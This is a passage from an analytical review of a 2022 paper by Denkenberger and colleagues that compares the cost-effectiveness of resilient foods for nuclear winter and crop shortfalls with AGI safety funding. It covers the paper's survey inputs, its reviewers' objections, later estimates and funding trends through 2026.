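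A reader of *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* objected that 7% a year would mean a war every 14 years, which is hard to believe after seven decades without one. Denkenberger agreed that the record should cut off the high end of the range, and the 2022 paper makes the correction. The authors fit a beta distribution, a curve for probabilities with parameters *a* and *b* and mean *a*/(*a* + *b*), to the fault tree's range. The fit gives *a* = 0.61 and *b* = 30.19, for a mean of about 2%. Each year without war adds 1 to *b*. The current warning systems date from about 1975, so 47 years without war raise *b* to 77.19 and lower the mean to about 0.8%.

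The authors then keep adding quiet years for as long as the preparation might last, and average the results to get 0.6%. They call this a lower bound because it assumes peace continues. It also leaves out deliberate attacks and any war with China.

Sandberg's estimate of the chance of nuclear war starts at 0.7% for 2022. According to the paper, this follows from 77 years without nuclear war, assuming no other information. The standard calculation with a uniform prior gives about 1.3%. Denkenberger's 2018 comments explain that Sandberg had started from about 1.4% and adjusted it down to 0.7%. The lower number is therefore a judgment, and it weakens the case for resilient foods. The E model is more sensitive to the chance of nuclear war than to any other input.

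### Eight answers to a survey

ALLFED sent questions to 32 global catastrophic risk researchers to get the S model's estimates of lasting harm. It asked how much of humanity's potential a full-scale nuclear war would destroy, how much of that loss ALLFED's work had already averted, and how much more $100 million would avert. It also asked the same three questions about 10% shortfalls.

Only eight people replied. Four were affiliated with ALLFED, and two of the paper's authors were among the eight. Denkenberger and colleagues say that ALLFED members would probably overestimate both the harm from nuclear war and the value of resilient foods. They also concede that the wording could raise the estimates, because asking about the "reduction" in humanity's potential implies that there is one. They included the survey anyway to add views besides their own.

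The survey results changed a great deal after 2018, when seven of 31 researchers had replied. The mean loss from nuclear war rose from 17% to 42%. One more reply could not have caused this, since adding an answer of 100% to seven that average 17% raises the mean only to 27%. Either some people gave new answers or the authors calculated the mean differently, and the paper does not explain which. Denkenberger had said in 2018 that his own estimates were close to the survey's median, so even the earlier means were more favorable to food than his estimates were.

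The survey also includes an estimate that ALLFED has already averted 4% of the lasting harm from nuclear war, for less than $1 million of mostly volunteer time. Asked about the 2018 figures, which were about the same, Denkenberger called them "a little high." He still thought existing work could save many lives, for example if officials found the papers online during a crisis or journalists who knew ALLFED ran hopeful stories.

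The 13% loss from a 10% shortfall is the least convincing of the survey's results, and the S model is more sensitive to it than to any other food input. The authors point out that 80,000 Hours, an organization that ranks causes by importance, estimates a loss of about 20% from extreme climate change, but that is also a judgment, and it concerns a different event. Sandberg's estimate of 0.03% is more than 400 times lower than the survey's 13%.

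### Would a food plan make war worse?

A food plan creates moral hazard if leaders who no longer fear nuclear winter build more weapons. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate this effect from the end of the Cold War. When scientists warned of nuclear winter, the expected death toll of a full-scale war rose about tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions. Arsenals then shrank by about 20% before the Cold War ended, and Mikhail Gorbachev cited the nuclear winter studies as one reason. The authors think this reduced the possible damage by only about 10%, since the last warheads in a large arsenal are meant for less populated targets.

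They divide the 10% fall in damage by the 1,000% rise in expected deaths, get 0.01, and conclude that moral hazard would cancel about 1% of the benefit of preparation. The S model uses 4% to allow for error. The E model uses 0.4%, because the Soviet Union was also going bankrupt and might have cut its arsenal anyway.

The step from 0.01 to 1% is hard to defend. A food plan that removed all fear of nuclear winter would reverse the tenfold rise, and based on the history in the paper, that should increase the possible damage by about 10%. Preparation that would otherwise avert 20% of the harm would then avert only 12%, losing 40% of its benefit. This case is extreme because few leaders would trust an untested plan so completely. Even with that loss, every ratio in the results would stay above 1.

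### Results

The table compares each dollar spent on food with one more dollar for AGI safety after $3 billion of spending.

| Dollar spent on food | S model: ratio | S model: confidence | E model: ratio | E model: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |
| Average | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| Next | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |

The running text differs from these figures in places. It gives a ratio of 3 for the last dollar in the E model, and it puts the next dollar at five times the average in the S model and three times in the E model. The table implies 20 and 10 times, as expected from logarithmic returns for programmes of this size after $1 million of earlier spending. The preprint's abstract also has older, slightly higher confidences.

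The two sets of inputs agree on all three results for food, whereas for loss of industry they agreed only on the next dollar. The next-dollar result for food is also less sensitive to how much money counts as already spent. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that companies and others may have put tens of millions of dollars into mushrooms and gas-fed bacteria for their own reasons. If $10 million of that counts, the next-dollar ratio with Sandberg's inputs drops from 100 to about 25, which still clearly favors food.

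If the distributions were lognormal, the published ranges would imply that the average dollar for food is worth about 200 times as much as a dollar for AGI safety in the S model and 100 times as much in the E model, ten times the published ratios. As with loss of industry, a few extreme draws must be raising the mean for AGI safety.

The number of safety researchers could produce such draws. The model takes it from a normal distribution, with 90% of values between 90 and 1,000, so about 2% of draws are negative. The authors do not say how the model handles these. If it replaces them with a field of one person, that person is worth about 500 times as much as a typical researcher, and the mean for AGI safety rises roughly tenfold. That would explain the published ratios, and it would also mean that the table understates the advantage of food on the authors' own inputs.

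In the sensitivity test, by contrast, moving three inputs in the S model to the pessimistic end of their ranges is enough to make AGI safety the better use of the next dollar. The E model requires five, because its ranges are narrower. As in 2021, the authors did not vary the AGI inputs, although Cotton-Barratt and Dewey's "few orders of magnitude" could by itself cancel a ratio of 100.

The authors recommend spending most of the $100 million within a few years, since a war or eruption could come at any time and experts in the relevant industries could start work quickly. Using a 2017 source, they estimate that AGI safety receives about $10 million a year, so resilient foods would receive more for a while. Denkenberger wrote in 2018 that he did not want to reduce funding for AGI safety.

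### Two catastrophes in one world

The model treats nuclear war and AGI as independent, though Denkenberger and colleagues concede that each would affect the other. A war that ended industrial civilization could prevent anyone from building AGI, for better or worse. They say the links are too complicated to model rigorously and leave them for future work.

They think a more serious problem is what philosophers call "cluelessness", the inability to foresee most of an action's consequences. Over millions or billions of years, unforeseen events could outweigh anything that a food plan or a research grant achieves. The authors answer that both kinds of spending could do harm and neither is obviously more likely to, so they compare only the cases in which each does good. This is a fair way to rank the two, but it leaves open whether either improves the far future at all. The authors say this uncertainty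 greatly lowers their overall confidence, and they suggest a model that covers less than 1,000 years.

### The case from 10% shortfalls alone

The authors argue that 10% shortfalls alone would justify the food programme, even for a funder who gives no weight to the far future, because such shortfalls are fairly likely and kill people now. They cite a British government study that put the chance of extreme weather hitting several major farming regions at once at about 1% a year and rising. Preparing for 10% shortfalls would save a life for $0.20 to $400, according to the 2016 estimate. The same AGI calculation, counting only people alive when a catastrophe strikes, gives $16 to $12,000 per life saved. For good global health charities, the authors quote $900 to $7,000 a life.

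This opens up other sources of money, such as humanitarian aid. That aid is about $30 billion a year by the authors' figure, so the whole food programme would cost about 0.3% of one year's aid. A sudden rise in food prices hurts the same poor people aid agencies already serve, and most of the preparation for such a rise would also help if the sun were blocked.

The present-day case does not depend on the survey, the 13% figure or the far future, but it still relies on Denkenberger and Pearce's 2016 judgments about how far a plan would raise the chance of feeding everyone. The authors say that after a 10% loss the world would still have enough food, but people would starve because they could not afford it. Emergency cash or subsidized grain might therefore save many of the same lives, and the paper does not compare their cost with that of resilient foods.

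## Reviewers' objections and how the inputs have aged, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 the Unjournal, which publishes experts' evaluations of research outside the usual journal system, released three evaluations of the 2022 paper. The evaluators were Alex Bates, who specializes in cost-effectiveness analysis, Anca Hanea, who specializes in risk and expert judgment, and Scott Janzwood, who specializes in science policy. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Taylor, 2023) compiles their scores out of 100.

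| | Bates | Hanea | Janzwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 40 | 80 | 65 |
| Advancing knowledge and practice | 30 | 80 | 70 |
| Methods | 50 | 70 | no score |
| Logic and communication | 60 | 85 | 80 |
| Relevance to global priorities | 90 | 85 | 80 |

An average of the overall scores would mean little, because Janzwood did not feel qualified to judge the methods, Hanea had never worked on catastrophic risk, and only Bates examined the cost-effectiveness argument in detail. Bates thought the topic extremely important but concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI risk to food based on this paper alone. Denkenberger, Sandberg, Tieman and Pearce replied to many of the points in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations* (2023).

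### AGI safety as the yardstick

Bates's main complaint was that the paper compares resilient foods with AGI safety instead of with doing nothing. A high ratio could mean that resilient foods are very good value or that AGI safety is very poor value. Spending on resilient foods could do net harm and still look better in the comparison if spending on AGI safety did more harm.

Denkenberger and colleagues replied with an absolute benchmark that was not available when they published. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, had estimated the value of its last dollar at one world saved per $200 trillion. That is 0.005 trillionths of far-future potential per dollar, and they calculate that spending on resilient foods is about 10,000 times better. They give two figures for their own median that differ by a factor of four, but either figure is far above the benchmark.

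The published range for AGI safety implies a median of about 0.4 trillionths per dollar, some 90 times Open Philanthropy's figure. By that benchmark, the paper's estimate for AGI safety is high, so resilient foods probably do not compare well because AGI safety was underestimated. The authors did not use the benchmark to address this concern.

It is harder to say what would happen without the spending. Bates pointed out that if resilient foods are cheap enough for poor people to buy when prices soar, whoever makes them stands to earn enormous profits, so companies might develop them without charity. The published reply does not address this. In the paper, Denkenberger and colleagues argue that the firms now making protein from gas or sugar from wood do not plan for global catastrophes, and so would not work out how to convert factories quickly. This is plausible for a nuclear war, after which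 no investor can count on being paid, but less so for a 10% shortfall, when markets would mostly keep working.

Bates added that a direct comparison makes sense only if the two causes share a fixed budget. The authors answered that they wanted to attract money to resilient foods, not take it from AGI safety. Their answer strengthens Bates's point, because if nobody has to choose between the causes, it is more natural to compare each with doing nothing. The ratio is still useful to a donor who funds both from a single budget.

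### Whether the first dollar buys anything

According to the paper, the first dollars spent on food are the most valuable. Bates instead read the programme as an effort to invent a food. On his reading, spending achieves nothing until the food exists, so the whole benefit comes from the last dollar.

Denkenberger and colleagues replied that the programme consists of separate pieces of planning, research and piloting, and that early research costs little and raises the chance of success. They are right about planning, because a government that knows which crops to move and how to ration is better off even if nobody builds a pilot plant. Bates's objection fits the plants themselves better, because a partly built plant produces no food.

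Neither side gives evidence for the logarithmic curve in particular, and Bates was surprised that the authors had tried no other. The shape of returns to food spending affects the next-dollar ratios of 400 and 100, but not the average-dollar ratios of 20 and 10, which divide the programme's total benefit by its total cost.

### One expert and eight survey answers

Bates described the E model as a survey with a single respondent who was also a co-author. He suspected that Sandberg had seen the S model's results before choosing his inputs, and asked why a scholar of existential risk should estimate the returns to agricultural research. The authors replied that they had not shown Sandberg the S model's parameters, but accepted that people in a small field may all start from the same few early reports.

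Sandberg's estimate of lasting harm from a 10% shortfall is hundreds of times lower than the survey's, which supports the denial. But agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share the same structure and AGI calculation. Hanea asked how the authors knew that the structure was robust. They said that it covered more routes to lasting harm than an earlier version had, which is an improvement but doesn't test whether the structure is robust.

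Hanea also asked how the S model uses the survey. The authors explained that the model picks one of the eight answers at random in each of its 32,000 runs. Four respondents were affiliated with ALLFED, so about half of the draws use their answers. Bates suggested leaving out the answers from the authors and their associates to see what changed, but their reply does not include such a run.

Janzwood was less troubled by the authors' interest in the result. He considered self-advocacy common and partly unavoidable, because the people willing to analyze a subject this deeply usually have a stake in it. He disclosed that Sandberg is a friend and sat on his PhD committee. His defense works for ALLFED researchers writing the paper, but less well for their supplying half of the survey data. Janzwood also worried that a policymaker would mistake "84% confidence" for a frequency observed in trials,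 and suggested adding plain descriptions such as "high confidence".

### Discounting, cost and the robustness test

The 2022 paper gives a benefit 70 years away the same weight as one today. Economists normally discount later benefits, and Bates thought most economics editors would reject a paper that looked so far ahead without exploring the discount rate. The authors called this valuable future work but did not answer the objection.

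By a rough calculation, discounting each year of protection at 3% a year would cut the benefit of preparation by about 60% in the E model and 25% in the S model. That alone would not reverse the average-dollar results, and AGI safety would also lose value, by an amount that depends on when AGI arrives. Discounting all later centuries at the same rate would remove nearly all the far-future value of both resilient foods and AGI safety. That would leave the comparison of lives saved in the present generation, which also favors resilient foods.

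Bates objected most strongly to the cost estimate, calling it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could remove some 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war. The paper's means are a little lower, at $80 million and 30% in the S model. He saw no money in the budget for spreading the knowledge or supplying raw materials, and he thought the model assumed that food distribution would survive the war.

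Denkenberger and colleagues replied that the budget covers only work done before the disaster. They conceded that the estimate was "likely low" and that they had since revised their view of the cost upward, but gave no new figure. To offset this, they repeated that their estimate of the chance of war covers only some of the ways one could start. Doubling the cost halves the average ratio, so Sandberg's $40 million programme would have to cost $400 million, and the S model's $80 million programme $1.6 billion, for the average dollar to be only as cost-effective as AGI safety spending. The doubt about distribution remains, because distribution affects how much harm the preparation would avert at any budget.

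The robustness test has a similar gap. The authors could reverse their result only by moving three to five inputs to pessimistic values, and Bates objected that this relied on their judgment of how pessimistic those values should be. His example was the S model's lowest chance of nuclear war, 0.0048% a year. The reply explained how the model produced that number, but not why it should be the lower limit. Still, that is one war in about 21,000 years, and it is hard to argue for a much lower chance.

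The objection is stronger against the share of harm averted, whose pessimistic value in the E model is 10%. A plan that governments ignore would avert almost nothing. If Sandberg's programme averted 0.2% of the harm instead of 20%, and every other input stayed the same, the next dollar spent on it would do no more good than one spent on AGI safety.

### Later estimates by outsiders

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) looks for causes where donations could do unusual good. Its *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, based on three weeks of reading and interviews, estimated that a pilot of one resilient food would be about 14 times as cost-effective as a top charity recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. The same model gave a 53% chance that the pilot would do worse than such a charity, so the high average comes from a minority of very good outcomes.

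The chance of nuclear winter was among the largest uncertainties. A reader of CEARCH's report combined its three probability estimates using the geometric mean of odds, which gives less weight to the highest estimate than an ordinary average does. That change alone cut the result from 14 times to about 2.5 times.

In CEARCH's *Resilience to Nuclear and Volcanic Winter* (2024), Stan Pinsent estimated that a campaign costing about $1 million would avert 6,000 deaths in expectation, or roughly $170 per life. The campaign would press the governments of a few key countries to distribute food well, keep trading and adapt their farming. This estimate supports the case for saving lives now, since it falls within Denkenberger and Pearce's range of $0.20 to $400, although toward the expensive end. It also suggests that the best use of the money may be advocacy about ordinary food.

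ALLFED's staff disagreed with the ranking in comments on *Resilience to Nuclear and Volcanic Winter*, objecting that CEARCH had treated research as only pilots and field tests. They pointed out that much of CEARCH's analysis relied on studies of food production and trade that did not exist before groups like ALLFED. That is a good argument for the early research, but it does not show that the next study would be worth as much.

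A comparison with AI appeared in July 2026 in the discussion of *Introducing Impact List*, which announced a website that ranks philanthropists by the good their donations do. The site estimated that work on AI existential risk saves a life for $137, counting the next 100 years. Denkenberger noted that this was close to CEARCH's $170. He said that the peer-reviewed papers favor ALLFED with high probability, but that outside analyses put it "closer to on par with AI Safety". The $137 is weak evidence, because the site's creator relied heavily on language models for the estimates. But Denkenberger is the lead author of both papers, and the rough parity he conceded is far below a ratio of 10 or 20.

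### More money and more researchers

The paper put AGI safety funding at about $10 million a year. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders that together gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. The totals count some grants twice, and the largest entry for 2026, $1 billion from Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name), is for catastrophic risks generally. Even half the 2026 total would be more than 90 times the paper's figure. One Coefficient grant of $160 million is larger than the entire food programme.

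Philanthropic funding for AI safety may grow. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) starts from an estimate of $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which could support $37 billion to $100 billion a year in giving to all causes. How much of that would go to AI safety is unknown.

Organizations focused on AI safety also employ more people now, roughly 1,100 by 2025, with about 600 in technical research. The authors assumed 500 researchers by the time anyone builds dangerous AGI. At $6 million per career, those researchers would cost $3 billion, which is the total spending at which the authors estimate the value of the next dollar for AGI safety. At the 2026 rate, funders would spend that much in under two years. If returns are logarithmic, this growth in staff and spending lowers the value of another dollar for AGI safety and so favors resilient foods.

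Spending on resilient foods has grown too, though much less. The authors counted under $1 million. ALLFED received $1,154,000 through a single funder in 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave a team at Penn State about $3 million to develop emergency foods. If total spending is now $5 million, the next-dollar ratio in the E model falls from 100 to about 20, with the other inputs unchanged.

### Nuclear war and its effects

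By the paper's method, four more years without a nuclear war lower Sandberg's starting estimate only from 0.70% a year to 0.68%. The method doesn't account for Russia's invasion of Ukraine or for how AI might unsettle nuclear deterrence. ALLFED warned in its review of 2025 that geopolitical tension and competition over AI may be raising the risk. Climate modelers still disagree about whether burning cities would send enough soot high enough to cause a severe nuclear winter.

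Recent studies by ALLFED's researchers push in both directions:

- Blouin and colleagues found that changing which crops farmers grow where could roughly double world food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter. A plan for this needs little new technology, which makes cheap preparation more valuable and industrial foods less necessary.
- Another model suggests that a war between the US and Russia would destroy 3% of the world's industry directly but could cut industrial output by 25% as supply chains failed. That makes the war worse, and it also makes it harder to expand gas-fed bacteria or convert paper mills.
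- A third study found that frost could cut off piped water for more than two billion people. Food preparations would do nothing about that.

Using an earlier model of a sun-blocking catastrophe with almost no international trade, ALLFED (2022) reported that countries could feed about 19% of the world's people if they changed nothing, 63% if they managed food stocks and stopped using crops for animal feed and biofuel, and 82% if they also relocated crops and produced resilient foods. The last step added 19 percentage points, compared with 44 for the step before it.

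Pearce has kept working on the engineering. In 2025 he, Denkenberger and others published a study of how people could modify cars to generate electricity from wood gas after a loss of industry.

### An illustration with changed inputs

Expected dates for AGI have moved much closer since 2021. This matters because the authors assume that food preparation stops being useful once AGI arrives, and in Sandberg's inputs it stays useful for 75 years. The table shows how the rough values per dollar, obtained by multiplying the E model's means, change with the inputs. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. The new values are illustrative, not forecasts.

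| Inputs | Food (trillionths of far-future potential per dollar) | AGI safety (same unit) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the 2022 E model | 130 | 1.7 | 75 |
| Preparation useful for 5 years, not 75 | 9 | 1.7 | 5 |
| AGI risk of 30%, not 5.4% | 9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Safety field of 1,100, not 500 | 9 | 4.4 | 2 |
| Each researcher paid for 5 years ($1 million) and attracting no others | 9 | 11 | 0.8 |

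The first two changes bring food and AGI safety almost level. Accounting for the larger safety field then puts food ahead again. The last row follows from the short horizon. If AGI is five years away, a donor doesn't have to pay for a 30-year career, but a new researcher also has little time to attract others.

These products of means favor food more than the full model does. The full model's published average ratio was 10, compared with 75 from multiplying the means. Applying the first two changes to the published ratios gives about 0.1 in the E model and 0.9 in the S model, and the larger field raises those to about 0.3 and 2. However, Sandberg's 0.5% chance of war is an average over many decades of assumed peace. His starting figure of 0.7% suits the next five years better and would raise every food value by 40%.

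If AGI is near and its risk is high, the comparison between resilient foods and AGI safety depends on inputs that nobody knows to within a factor of ten. The large advantage for resilient foods in 2022 depended on AGI being either distant or fairly unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

### What funders did

ALLFED's main supporter has been the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and gives mostly to AI safety. The fund gave ALLFED $1,154,000 in 2021, which helped it get through the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund had also given ALLFED a grant.

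According to ALLFED, a grant investigator for one of its funders checked the model closely and was concerned that ALLFED had estimated a key parameter without accounting for all the evidence, in a way that favored its case. They revised the parameter together, and the conclusions barely changed. The parameter was probably the chance of nuclear war, because the 2022 paper's acknowledgments include thanks to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz for improving that estimate.

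In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund reduced its support so much that ALLFED had to halve its budget and cut staff. The fund's total giving fell only from $41 million to $35 million that year, according to Manifund, so ALLFED lost a larger share than grantees as a whole. Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors and also gives heavily to AI safety, funded an ALLFED project on US policy.

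The authors had recommended spending most of $100 million on resilient foods within a few years, but donors who knew both causes put nearly all of the new money into AI. ALLFED's largest matching campaign, in late 2025, offered to match $20,000.
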